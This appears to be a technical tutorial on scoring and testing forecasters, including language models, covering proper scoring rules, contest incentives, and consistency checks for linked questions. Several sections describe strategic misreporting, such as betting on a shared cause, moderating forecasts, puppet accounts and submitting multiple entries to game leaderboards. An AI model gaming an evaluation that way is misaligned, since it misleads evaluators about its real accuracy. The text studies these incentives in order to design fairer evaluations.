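In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who had the same information but always predicted values that were much too high. Over all cases, the average log penalty was 1.22 for the ideal forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. When the researchers counted only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower penalty, 1.88 against 2.30. When outcomes were predictable enough, the ideal forecaster did better on these extreme cases too.

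Evaluators can safely drop a question if they asked for a conditional forecast. Schervish and colleagues describe such forecasts, which the evaluator scores only if the stated condition occurs. For example, an evaluator can ask how likely a policy is to pass if A wins, and ignore the answer if B wins. The best report is the true conditional probability, 90% in the earlier example. It is a mistake to ask for the policy's overall chance of passing, which is 58%, and then ignore the question if B wins. The best report is then still 90%, so the evaluator has made it risk-free to bet on A.

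### Wrongly recorded outcomes

A strictly proper score encourages a forecaster to report the probability of the answer the evaluator will record, which may differ from what actually happens. If the evaluator records the opposite answer for a share η of questions, an event with probability *p* will be recorded as "yes" with probability η + (1 − 2η)*p*.

When errors in the recorded answers are independent across questions, contradictory forecasts can score better than coherent ones. If 5% of answers are recorded wrongly, the best reports for the three candidates rise from 40%, 35% and 25% to 41%, 36.5% and 27.5%, which add up to 105%. With 100 equally likely candidates, the best report for each rises from 1% to 5.9%, and the total reaches 590%. The theorem still applies to the recorded answers, but these can show two winners or none, so forecasts that contradict each other about the election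 may be coherent about the records. An evaluator can avoid this problem by settling every question about an election from one checked result.

Paleka and colleagues' result about keeping log-score forecasts away from the extremes comes from the same problem. In their toy model, a forecaster who never goes below a limit *t* or above 1 − *t* pays an average penalty of

½ + η − *t*(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − *t*),

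which is lowest when *t* = 2η/(1 + 2η). With 5% errors, using the best limit lowers the average penalty from 0.550 to 0.545. The gain, 2η − ln(1 + 2η), shrinks quickly as records improve, and with 1% errors it is only 0.0002. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for questions that an AI search tool had settled. On a set with many near-certain events, the gain from caution could be larger than in this model, because a single wrong record can then add a huge log penalty.

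### Coherent forecasts can still be insincere

A system can give coherent forecasts without reporting what it believes. Moderation and shared-cause betting both produce coherent forecasts, and the theorem does not rule them out, because no coherent set of forecasts scores better than another in every outcome.

A system can also make incoherent beliefs look coherent. Norton considers a person whose degrees of belief in several exclusive outcomes don't add up to 100%, and who uses them as weights to calculate the expected Brier penalty. This person minimizes the expected penalty by reporting the beliefs scaled to add up to 100%. Someone who is 60% confident in each of two candidates would therefore report 50% for each. Norton says this rewards lying about one's beliefs.

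A forecaster can correct contradictory probabilities only by considering the outcomes together. Suppose a system sees "Will A win?" and "Will B win?" separately and believes 60% in each case. It expects to score best on each question by reporting 60%. If exactly one of them must win, those answers score worse in total than 50% on each, whoever wins, but the system can't tell this from either question alone.

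### Training with proper scores

Developers can also use a proper score as the reward when they train a forecasting model. The theorem and the definition of strict properness describe the best possible report, but training may stop well short of it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of score matters by training the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five times, changing only which strictly proper score they used.

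The training set contained 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. For each question, the model produced eight forecasts, and training made forecasts like the better-scoring ones more likely. Besides the Brier and log scores, the researchers used the spherical score and two "beta" scores. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 50%. They tested each model on 965 other questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

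| Score used in training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| No forecasting training | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

Training on each of the five scores improved the model but produced a different forecaster. One reason is that the scores weight the same improvements differently. If an event happens, raising its forecast from 5% to 10% improves the log score about seven times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%, but improves the Brier score only about twice as much. The same final forecast is best under both scores, but a short training run stops at a different point on the way to it depending on which score is used.

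The small differences in the table are not reliable, because each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log training three times each, the models trained on the log score had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066). A statistical breakdown of the errors showed a more consistent difference, with forecasts from Brier training making more use of relevant information and those from log training having less random variation.

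Training on a strictly proper score does not guarantee coherent forecasts. Turtel and colleagues gave their model one question at a time, so its answers to linked questions could become consistent only by each becoming more accurate. The answers also varied between attempts, and taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610. With that much variation, separate answers about A and B will often fail to add up to 100%, even if the model had nothing to gain from contradicting itself.

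## What changes when only the highest score counts

Under a strictly proper score, honest reporting gives the best expected total. A contestant who wants first place instead tries to maximize the chance of having the highest total, which can rise even as the expected total gets worse. The two goals differ most when many questions share a cause, and the theorem about contradictory forecasts does not rule out betting on that cause.

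### A hidden coin behind every question

Paleka and colleagues give an example in *Pitfalls*. Someone flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret. If it lands heads, every question in the test has a 2/3 chance of the answer "yes". If it lands tails, the chance is 1/3. A forecaster who can't see the coin should consider each "yes" 50% likely, so the honest forecast is 50% for every question. One rival bets on heads and answers 2/3 to every question, while another bets on tails and answers 1/3. The table shows their expected log scores per question, where higher is better.

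| Forecast for every question | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (bets on heads) | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 (bets on tails) | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score because the scoring rule is strictly proper. But whichever way the coin lands, one of the bettors has a better expected score. The honest forecaster comes first only if between 41.5% and 58.5% of the answers turn out to be "yes". With 10 questions, that requires exactly five, which happens 14% of the time. With 100 questions the chance is about 4%, and with 400 it is below 0.1%. Adding questions therefore makes it more certain that the bettor who guessed the coin correctly will win, even though more questions normally make a test fairer.

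A bet helps more when there are more honest rivals. Against one, it wins about half the time, which is no better than an honest forecast would do if the organisers broke ties at random. Against nine, it raises the chance of first place from 10% to about 50%. If all ten contestants bet, five each way, each has a 10% chance again, and all the forecasts are worse than honest ones.

In a real test, a bettor also has to choose which outcome to bet on. Paleka and colleagues note that it could pick the more likely outcome, or the one that would make the other questions easier to predict.

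This can distort a leaderboard even if nobody bets deliberately. If an evaluator tests many models with different biases, some will happen to be biased toward the actual outcome, and one of those will probably come first. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the top score overstates the winner's ability. In the coin example, the winner's published score would be −0.64. On new questions with a new coin, the same system would average −0.75, below the honest forecaster it had beaten.

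### Entering both bets

A developer who can enter two systems doesn't have to guess the coin, because one can bet on heads and the other on tails. One of the two will then beat the honest forecaster 86% of the time with 10 questions and 96% of the time with 100, and the developer can advertise only that one. A developer who can see the scores before submitting can get the same effect by testing both systems privately and submitting only the better one.

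With several shared causes, the developer needs more entries to cover every case. Three independent causes, each with two possible outcomes, give eight combinations, so a limit of two entries per developer leaves most of them uncovered. A limit of one is safer, but it works only if the organisers can tell who is behind each entry.

The data-science platform Kaggle let each participant submit up to two statistical models in its annual contest to predict American college basketball games, according to Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. A forecaster could also open puppet accounts and use them to make bad forecasts on the questions the main account had answered, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021) describe in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. This improves the main account's score on platforms that score people relative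 to the other forecasters.

### Why a clear leader plays safe

A contestant who is already well ahead has the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that, when the highest total wins and the events are independent, having many events does not always make contestants roughly honest. Many people had assumed that it would, and the statistician David Aldous wrote in 2019 that honesty was best "in the long run".

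In one counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, which is always either 90% or 10%. The others know nothing and report about 50%. The informed forecaster is more likely to win by reporting 70% instead of 90%, and 30% instead of 10%. This holds for any number of events from 32 up.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a rival who always reports 50% gets exactly 0.25. A leader who honestly reports 90% for the likelier outcome of each event beats that only if more than 70% of the events turn out the likelier way, whereas a leader who reports 70% needs only more than 60%. The moderate forecasts therefore win whenever the honest ones would, and in some other cases too. Their expected score is worse, but the leader can accept that because only finishing first counts.

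The proof shows the direction of the incentive, but the incentive can be tiny. With 32 events, the honest leader loses only about 8 times in 10,000, so moderation can barely improve the chance of winning. Moderation helps more when the leader's advantage is small compared with luck. Suppose there are 100 events, each with a true probability of 60% or 40%. Against a rival who always reports 50%, honest forecasts win 84.5% of the time, while forecasts moderated to 55% or 45% win 93.6% of the time. With 1,000 events, honest forecasts already win 99.9% of the time.

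Monroe and colleagues also found that contestants stay roughly honest when two rivals of similar skill are unsure of each other's forecasts, so that each expects to win between about 20% and 80% of the time. In that range, each small improvement in score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, so the forecasts that maximize the score also nearly maximize the chance of winning. This no longer holds for a contestant who is far ahead or far behind.

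They suspect this case is rare in practice. In a group of many good forecasters, each one has to beat the best score of all the others, which usually takes some luck. Even a skilled contestant then gains by taking risks, and weaker ones gain more. With a single event, everyone has an incentive to exaggerate. An informed forecaster who knows the event has a 90% chance does best by reporting 100%. An ignorant rival does best by choosing 0% or 100% at random, and wins 30% of the time.

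So an evaluator should expect moderation mainly from a system with a secure lead, and bets from systems that are behind or in a crowded field. Linked questions make the bets more powerful. In the coin example, a correct bet improves the average log score by about 0.06, however many questions there are. A correct bet can take first place from the leader only if the lead is smaller than that.

In the earlier example of policies that depend on an election, a gap of less than 0.10 between two systems' average Brier scores could come entirely from one of them guessing the election's outcome.

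Monroe's leader plays safe by moving towards its rivals' forecasts, which are at 50%. If most of the rivals had bet on candidate A, a leader could protect its position by leaning towards A as well, rather than towards 50%.

Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, with enough independent events, the best forecaster usually wins even though the contestants misreport their probabilities. The misreporting may then be acceptable to an organiser who only wants to find the best forecaster, but not to one who also wants to use the probabilities.

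### What human contestants have done

The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to aiming for first place instead of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner's method, which was to divide the probability that a set of predictions was accurate by the number of competitors making similar ones. The best entry under this rule is plausible but unusual, since a correct prediction that everyone shares doesn't put anyone ahead.

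Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, had the same aim. According to the entry form, contestants could gain no strategic advantage by giving dishonest predictions. Stein-Perlman called this "totally false", and Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* quotes his explanation: "I don't care about expected score, just probability of doing very well."

Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's basketball contest in 2017, used statistics to choose his entry. Witkowski and colleagues describe the three parts of his method: a model of who would win each game, a model of what the other contestants would submit, and a search for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which earned prizes.

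These accounts show why people use the strategy, but they are weak evidence of how well it works, because they come from people who did well. Nobody interviews the contestants who took the same risks and lost. Simulations avoid this problem because they include the losers. Paleka and colleagues report that in Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, forecasters could improve their chances of a high place even when the questions were not correlated. They could bet on an important shared cause if there was one, and otherwise deliberately disagree with the other forecasters.

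Sempere and Lawsen also show that contestants can improve their average score by skipping questions. If someone has an average Brier score of 0.16, answering a question with a probability between 40% and 60% will worsen that average, because even the best possible score on the question is worse than 0.16. Organisers can prevent this by requiring an answer to every question, but that does not remove the incentive to bet.

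The evidence is weaker for language models. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues thought it was unclear whether any model used such a strategy, because the models' answers were not very consistent.

### Picking the winner by lottery

Changing the scoring rule can't fully solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest makes honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, but a contestant can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one.

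Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better scores. In a contest with *n* entrants, each one has a chance of

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own average score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. An entrant can't change the others' scores, so the only way to improve its odds is to improve its own expected score, and honest forecasts do that best. This holds however the questions are linked, because links don't affect expected values.

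The drawback is that the entrants' odds of winning hardly differ. In a three-way contest between the honest forecaster and the two coin bettors, the honest one wins 34.3% of the time and each bettor wins 32.9%. With *n* entrants, none can have more than a 2/*n* chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster wins at most 4% of the time in a field of 50. The lottery also rewards multiple entries. A developer who entered both bettors would win almost two-thirds of the time.

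Witkowski and colleagues proved that, with one event and two forecasters, no truthful contest in a broad class picks the better forecaster more often than this. They also showed that no truthful contest in that class can rank entrants correctly by the log score, because the log score's penalties have no upper limit.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate entrant becomes almost certain to win the prize, but only if the questions are independent. With the hidden coin, the bettor who guessed correctly has a 35.6% chance of winning each lottery, compared with 34.3% for the honest forecaster. Over enough questions, that small difference lets the bettor win more lotteries, so the honest forecaster loses in this version too.

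*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2025) proved the first guarantees for linked questions. Its method, multiplicative weights, picks the winner at random, with each entrant's probability proportional to exp(η × total score). The organiser sets η. At zero, every entrant has the same chance, and at very high values the highest total almost always wins. With a small η, no single question changes the odds by much, so honest or nearly honest forecasts remain an entrant's best strategy.

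Their guarantee depends on what they call block correlation. Each question may depend strongly on a block of up to *b* questions, counting itself. Knowing the answers to all the questions outside the block must change that question's probability by less than a small amount *c*. In American congressional elections, for example, the races within one state could form a block, and *c* would have to be larger than the effect of a national swing on a race's probability.

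Suppose the organiser wants the winner's accuracy to be within ε of the best entrant's, except with probability δ. Accuracy here means how close an entrant's beliefs are to the true probabilities, measured by the average squared difference. With *n* entrants, it is enough to have

400 × *b*² × ln(8*n*/δ) / ε²

questions, provided that *c* is no more than ε/20. Doubling the size of the blocks therefore quadruples the number of questions.

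The number of questions required quickly becomes impractical. With 20 entrants, an allowed gap of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 1.3 million unlinked questions. If each question belongs to a block of eight, such as forecasts of one share price on eight dates, it requires 83 million. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer questions may well be enough. For instance, eight exact copies of a question contain as much information as one, which suggests eight times as many questions instead of 64. But the guarantee also uses a value of η so cautious that, even without links, a system with an average Brier score of 0.10 over 500 questions would be only 3% more likely to win than one with 0.20.

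The guarantee doesn't cover the hidden coin. With many questions, the answers to all but one reveal how the coin landed and change the probability for the remaining question from 50% to about 67% or 33%, far more than the limit of a quarter of a percentage point in the example above. Frongillo and colleagues use almost the same coin, with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, to show that some links between questions make it impossible to identify the best forecaster reliably.

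### Scoring entrants against their best rivals

Organisers have been reluctant to draw winners at random. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no important competition that has used either kind of lottery. They propose a contest without a lottery that reduces the role of luck by comparing forecasts with an estimate of the true probability instead of the outcome.

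Suppose an event with a true chance of 5% happens. A good forecaster who said 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88. WOMAC instead compares the 6% with the average forecast of the most accurate other contestants. If that average is 4%, the penalty is only 0.0004. To calculate the average for each contestant and question, WOMAC ranks the other contestants by their Brier scores on the remaining questions and averages the top few percent's forecasts on that question.

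Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on two sets of human forecasts, the larger from 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in a 2023 contest. They repeatedly scored people on some of the questions and checked how well those scores predicted their Brier scores on ten others. WOMAC scores were better predictors than ordinary Brier scores. Luck can matter a lot in a contest like this. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* reports that the median participant with a record as a "superforecaster" finished only in the 70th percentile.

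A shared cause could undermine both the method and the test, because WOMAC assumes that the questions are independent. If the hidden coin lands heads, the contestants with the best Brier scores are those who bet on heads, so the comparison forecast becomes 2/3. The honest forecaster then gets a penalty for saying 50%, while the successful bettors get none. Leaving out one question doesn't help, because all the others depend on the same coin. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest fitting a separate model to each cluster of related questions, but the same thing would happen within a cluster that depends on one coin.

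The test has a similar weakness. Its ten held-out questions were a random sample from the same contest as the other questions, so a lucky guess about something that affected the whole year could improve a person's score on both sets.

Srinivasan and colleagues' theory supports honesty only in an ideal contest, where organisers could compare forecasts directly with the true probabilities. Honest reporting would then be an equilibrium under a range of plausible assumptions, meaning that no contestant could gain by being the only one to misreport. The researchers have not proved this for WOMAC.

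### Testing over separate periods

All these methods have trouble when one event, such as an election, affects the whole test, because the evaluator sees it happen only once. Frongillo and colleagues point out that a forecaster who bet correctly may have known something the others didn't. An evaluator can tell whether a system was well informed or lucky from several elections, but not from one.

Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Each period needs its own forecast date as well as its own resolution date. If a system makes all its forecasts in September 2024, questions about 2025 and 2026 both depend on the same presidential election. For the same reason, ForecastBench's eight resolution dates do not count as eight periods.

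Suppose each period has its own fair coin and enough questions that scores are close to their expected values. A bettor's average score over all the periods then beats the honest forecaster's only if the bettor guesses more than about 75% of the coins correctly. The table shows how often one bettor does this, and how often at least one of 10 or 100 bettors does when they guess independently.

| Periods | One bettor | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
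|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 43% | 99.6% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 3% | 23% |

After a few periods, most individual bettors will score below the honest forecaster, but on a leaderboard with many entries, a bettor can still finish first. Even after ten periods, the best of 100 bettors would almost certainly rank above the honest forecaster. An evaluator needs far fewer periods to compare two systems chosen in advance than to find the best of a hundred.

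The scores for separate periods are also more informative than their average. Paleka and colleagues compare this with finance, where investors judge a fund by how much its returns vary as well as by their average. In the coin example, the bettor's score jumps between −0.64 and −0.87, while the honest forecaster's stays near −0.69. An evaluator would still have to avoid rewarding steadiness for its own sake, since that would encourage moderate forecasts.

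Past events can supply extra periods only if the model doesn't already know the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues found that the time between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release was shrinking, which leaves fewer past months to test on. For a new model, most of the separate periods would have to come from live forecasts, so the evaluator would have to wait for the events to happen.

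## Writing linked questions and measuring contradiction

To measure contradiction, an evaluator chooses a logical relation, writes questions that satisfy it, collects a forecast for each one, and calculates how far the forecasts violate the relation. Faulty questions can produce the same apparent contradictions as a faulty system, so the evaluator needs to check the questions as carefully as the answers.

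### Ten relations and their rules

In *Consistency Checks*, Paleka and colleagues used ten relations. In the table, P, Q and R are events, f(P) is the probability the system gives to P, and "Q if P" is the probability of Q given that P happens. The last column gives forecasts that break each rule, in the same order as the questions.

| Check | Questions | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
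| Negation | P; not P | f(P) + f(not P) = 1 | 60%, 60% |
| Paraphrase | P; P reworded | f(P) = f(P reworded) | 70%, 40% |
| Consequence | P; Q, which must be true if P is | f(P) ≤ f(Q) | 50%, 40% |
| And | P; Q; both | f(both) is at most the smaller of f(P) and f(Q), and at least f(P) + f(Q) − 1 | 80%, 70%, 40% |
| Or | P; Q; at least one | f(at least one) is at least the larger of f(P) and f(Q), and at most f(P) + f(Q) | 20%, 30%, 60% |
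| AndOr | P; Q; both; at least one | f(P) + f(Q) = f(both) + f(at least one) | 50%, 40%, 20%, 60% |
| But | P; Q without P; at least one | f(at least one) = f(P) + f(Q without P) | 50%, 30%, 70% |
| Cond | P; Q if P; both | f(P) × f(Q if P) = f(both) | 50%, 90%, 30% |
| CondCond | P; Q if P; R if P and Q; all three | f(P) × f(Q if P) × f(R if P and Q) = f(all three) | 50%, 80%, 50%, 40% |
| ExpEvidence | P; Q; P if Q; P if not Q | f(P) = f(P if Q) × f(Q) + f(P if not Q) × (1 − f(Q)) | 90%, 50%, 90%, 10% |

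Some rules are stricter than others. The AndOr forecasts in the table would pass both the And rule and the Or rule. With 50% for P and 40% for Q, the chance of both can be anything from 0% to 40%, and the chance of at least one can be anything from 50% to 90%. Only the AndOr rule, which connects all four forecasts, shows that 20% for both and 60% for at least one are inconsistent.

The choice of checks also determines which lazy strategies go undetected. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can pass Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence by answering 50% to every question. The same answers also pass Consequence, And, Or and AndOr. They fail only But, Cond and CondCond, so an evaluator who wants to catch this behaviour needs at least one of those three.

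Other researchers have reused the ten checks or chosen different ones. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied all ten to a model before and after training it to forecast. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses three relations: two descriptions of the same event, a chain of six nested events, and an event and its opposite. The paper treats agreement between descriptions as a precondition for the rest, because the other rules compare the probabilities of events, and a system whose probabilities depend on the wording rather than the event has no single probability for each event to compare.

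Yuan and colleagues add partitions, which are sets of options where exactly one must happen, so the probabilities have to sum to 100%. Partitions extend negation to races with more than two candidates and to the mutually exclusive ranges that prediction markets use.

### Writing the questions

Paleka and colleagues took 242 usable forecasting questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, derived 2,621 from news articles, and had a language model write 1,000 about events up to 2028. Each question has a title, a text that defines exactly what counts as "yes", and a date. GPT-4o then turned the questions into linked sets. Negation needs one of these questions, And needs two, and CondCond needs three.

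Most random combinations of questions make little sense. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40% by 2040. The rules of probability still apply to that question, but nobody would ask it, and a system's answer may not reflect how it handles normal questions. Paleka and colleagues therefore had a language model score 2,000 combinations for relevance from 0 to 10, and kept the 200 highest-scoring ones for each check. The model's instructions included an example of a sensible pair, an election and the next year's economic growth, and a pointless one that 's the same election with the men's deadlift record.

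The combined question then needs unambiguous wording. "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose between them, so the instructions recommend "Will either of the following occur: (a) P (b) Q?" The system receives only the combined question, so that question has to include every condition from both originals.

Paleka and colleagues give a combined question the later of the two original dates. If the combined question's text omits the earlier deadline, an event due by June could happen in October and count towards the combined question but not the original one.

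An evaluator could avoid this risk by printing both original questions in full and stating how to combine them. Paleka and colleagues decided against this format because it is unusual and might change how a system answers. Their choice is reasonable for studying normal behaviour, but printing the originals is safer if the evaluator mainly wants to avoid false alarms.

The answers also need to come from the same point of view. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving a model the same role, such as a weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions, because answers from different roles need not agree. All the forecasts in a set should have the same date, since news that arrives between forecasts can change an honest answer.

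### Checking that the link holds

A faulty link makes a coherent system look contradictory. Suppose an evaluator uses "Will B win?" as the negation of "Will A win?", although a third candidate is standing. A system that gives A 50%, B 40% and the third candidate 10% is coherent, but its answers for A and B add up to 90%, so the evaluator records a contradiction.

Dates can cause the same problem. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, the question's title is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but under its full text, landings up to the end of 2030 count. If a language model wrote the negation from the title alone, a landing in 2030 would make both answers "yes", so an honest forecaster's probabilities for the two questions would add up to more than 100%.

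Paleka and colleagues had a language model reject sets of questions that did not have the intended relation. Its instructions for Consequence include several traps, such as inferring that Asia will have at least 3 billion residents in 2050 if at least half the world's people live there. This follows only if the world population is at least 6 billion, so the model is told to reject the link. It is also told to reject a consequence that only makes the original conditions vaguer, but to accept one that replaces an infection rate of more than 15 per 100,000 with more than 10.

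Even these instructions contain a doubtful link. They give "a computer is connected to the internet" as a valid consequence of "a computer can receive emails", but a computer on a closed office network can receive internal email.

Yuan and colleagues also checked their questions with a language model and recorded how often it rejected a link. It rejected 1 of 1,581 negations, 25 of 1,587 chains of nested events and 35 of 404 partitions. Partitions are probably harder to write because the options must cover every possibility without overlapping.

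The researchers then read 50 approved sets of each kind and found no faulty ones. Finding none in 50 still allows a true fault rate of up to 5.8% for each kind, at 95% confidence, so faulty links could explain a contradiction rate of a few percent. This matters more as systems improve, because real contradictions become rarer while the faulty links stay in the test.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by building the events from a list of possible outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, divided a stock's next daily return into four ranges: below −1 standard deviation, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more. They asked about every event these ranges can form, except "none of them" and "any of them", which makes 14 questions. A program can work out all the links between these events, so nobody has to judge them. But this method works best for quantities with clear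 ranges and produces less natural questions.

### Conditional questions for shared causes

Two questions with a common cause usually have no logical link. A system can give candidate A a 50% chance of winning and a policy a 90% chance of becoming law without contradicting itself, because the policy may be likely to pass whoever wins.

To find a contradiction, the evaluator also has to ask how likely the policy is if A wins and if B wins. Suppose the system answers 90% and 10%. With the election at 50%, these answers imply that the policy has a 50% chance (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), not 90%. This is the ExpEvidence check from the table.

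If the system gives A a 100% chance of winning, the same answers imply 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 90%, which matches its forecast for the policy. The system is then coherent but overconfident. So the check catches a shared-cause bet only if the system answers the policy questions as if A were certain to win but gives A a lower chance when asked about the election.

The evaluator can also work out what each policy forecast assumes about the election:

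assumed chance that A wins = (forecast for the policy − forecast if B wins) / (forecast if A wins − forecast if B wins).

A forecast of 58% for the policy implies that A has a 60% chance of winning, and a forecast of 90% implies that A is certain to win. If the system gives A a 60% chance but makes twenty policy forecasts that all imply A is nearly certain to win, one careless answer can't explain the pattern.

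The condition has to meaningfully change the probability of the outcome being forecast. If the system gives the policy the same chance whoever wins, ExpEvidence can show that its unconditional forecast is wrong but can't test its forecast of the election. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) therefore kept only items whose true conditional probabilities differed by at least 10 to 15 percentage points. Potash also left out targets with a true probability below 10% or above 90%, because forecasts near 0 or 1 would agree with each other almost automatically.

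Conditional questions also need precise wording. The rule uses the probability of the policy *given that* A wins, which can differ from its probability if someone *made* A win. In most elections, news that A has won suggests that A's party also did well in the legislature, which makes the policy more likely to pass. If the evaluator asks about A being installed as president regardless of the vote, A's presidency is no longer evidence about the legislature.

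In one of Potash's examples, technicians charged some of 500 batteries slowly, and 59.8% of those kept most of their capacity. But the technicians used slow charging mainly for batteries from a newer production line, which lasted longer anyway. If someone picked any of the 500 at random and charged it slowly, it would have only a 52.6% chance of keeping most of its capacity. An evaluator who put 52.6% into a rule that needs 59.8% would wrongly conclude that correct answers contradict each other.

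Potash asked for the *given that* version with the phrase "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following". This wording makes clear that the condition is something the system finds out, not something anyone brings about.

### Measuring one contradiction

The simplest measure of contradiction is the size of the error. For negations and partitions, Yuan and colleagues square the difference between the total probability and 1, so forecasts of 60% for both an event and its opposite score 0.04. For nested events, they average the drops in probability from each event to the next broader one. If a system gives a candidate a 20% chance of winning by at least 10 points, 50% by at least 5 and 40% by at least 1, the only drop is from 50% to 40%. Averaged over the two steps, this gives a score of 0.05.

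These measures are easy to calculate but hard to compare. If a system's forecasts are 5 points too high for each of two options, the squared error of their sum is 0.01. With ten options, the same error on each gives 0.25.

Arbitrage profit provides a common unit for measuring contradiction, but only if the bettor's trading is limited somehow. If a bookmaker kept selling at contradictory prices, the bettor could repeat the same bets forever, and even a tiny contradiction would yield unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues solve this with an imaginary market whose price changes as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves an event's probability from *p* to *q* earns ln *q* − ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) − ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't.

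Suppose the system gives probability *a* to an event and *b* to its opposite. The bettor moves both forecasts to a coherent pair, choosing the pair that gives the same profit whatever happens. That guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

When both forecasts are 60%, the bettor moves them to 50% and earns ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.041 whoever wins. The total log penalty falls by the same amount, so the profit is the largest improvement in the log score that someone could guarantee by correcting the forecasts without knowing the outcome.

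The same formula works for two wordings of one question if *b* is one minus the forecast for the reworded version. If a system answers 70% and 40%, the bettor moves both to 55.5% and earns 0.095.

Paleka and colleagues also worked out the profit for Cond. If *m* is the product f(P) × f(Q if P) and *c* is the forecast for both events, it is

−2 ln(√(*mc*) + √((1 − *m*)(1 − *c*))).

The forecasts of 50%, 90% and 30% in the first table give *m* = 0.45 and a profit of 0.024. For most of the other checks, the formulas are too complicated to be useful, so a computer finds the profit numerically.

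Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only if the profit is at least 0.01. Systems rarely give exactly the same forecast twice, and this threshold allows for small differences, such as 48% once and 50% the next time. A profit of 0.01 is roughly what results from giving 50% to one party and 60% to the other when one of them must win. The coherent forecast for a three-candidate race, with 50% for A and 40% for B, would also just exceed the threshold if an evaluator wrongly treated the two as opposites.

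Their other measure, the frequentist metric, compares contradictions with ordinary sampling error. It imagines a forecaster who runs an accurate simulation of the world 400 times for each question and reports how often the event happened. Such a forecaster's answers for an event and its opposite would rarely add up to exactly 100%. For a negation, the metric is

|*a* + *b* − 1| / √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) + 0.001),

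where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. The check fails if the result is above 0.129, which would happen to the imaginary forecaster about 1% of the time. The figure of 400 sets how strict the test is and does not come from measuring any real system's variation.

| Event / opposite | Squared error | Log-market profit (fails from 0.01) | Frequentist metric (fails above 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|
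| 50% / 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 50% / 60% | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 0.143 |
| 60% / 60% | 0.0400 | 0.0408 | 0.288 |
| 89% / 1% | 0.0100 | 0.0571 | 0.303 |
| 1% / 96% | 0.0009 | 0.0103 | 0.135 |

The measures agree near 50% but differ at the extremes. Forecasts of 50%/60% and 89%/1% for an event and its opposite both miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the log-market profit is almost six times as large for 89%/1%. If an event has an 89% chance, its opposite has an 11% chance, which is eleven times the 1% forecast. Near 0% and 100%, a three-point gap can be enough to fail.

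An evaluator should report the average profit as well as the share of failed checks. A system that answered 50% and 59% to every pair would have an average profit of 0.008 but no failures, because the profit on each pair is just below the threshold.

### Separating contradictions from unstable answers

A threshold allows for some random variation, but it doesn't show whether a larger gap comes from unstable answers or a lasting contradiction. Potash separates the two by asking the same questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...".

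For each wording, Potash measures the difference in log-odds between a system's direct forecast and the one its conditional answers imply. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the policy example, the direct forecast is 90% and the implied one is 50%, so the difference is 2.20. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

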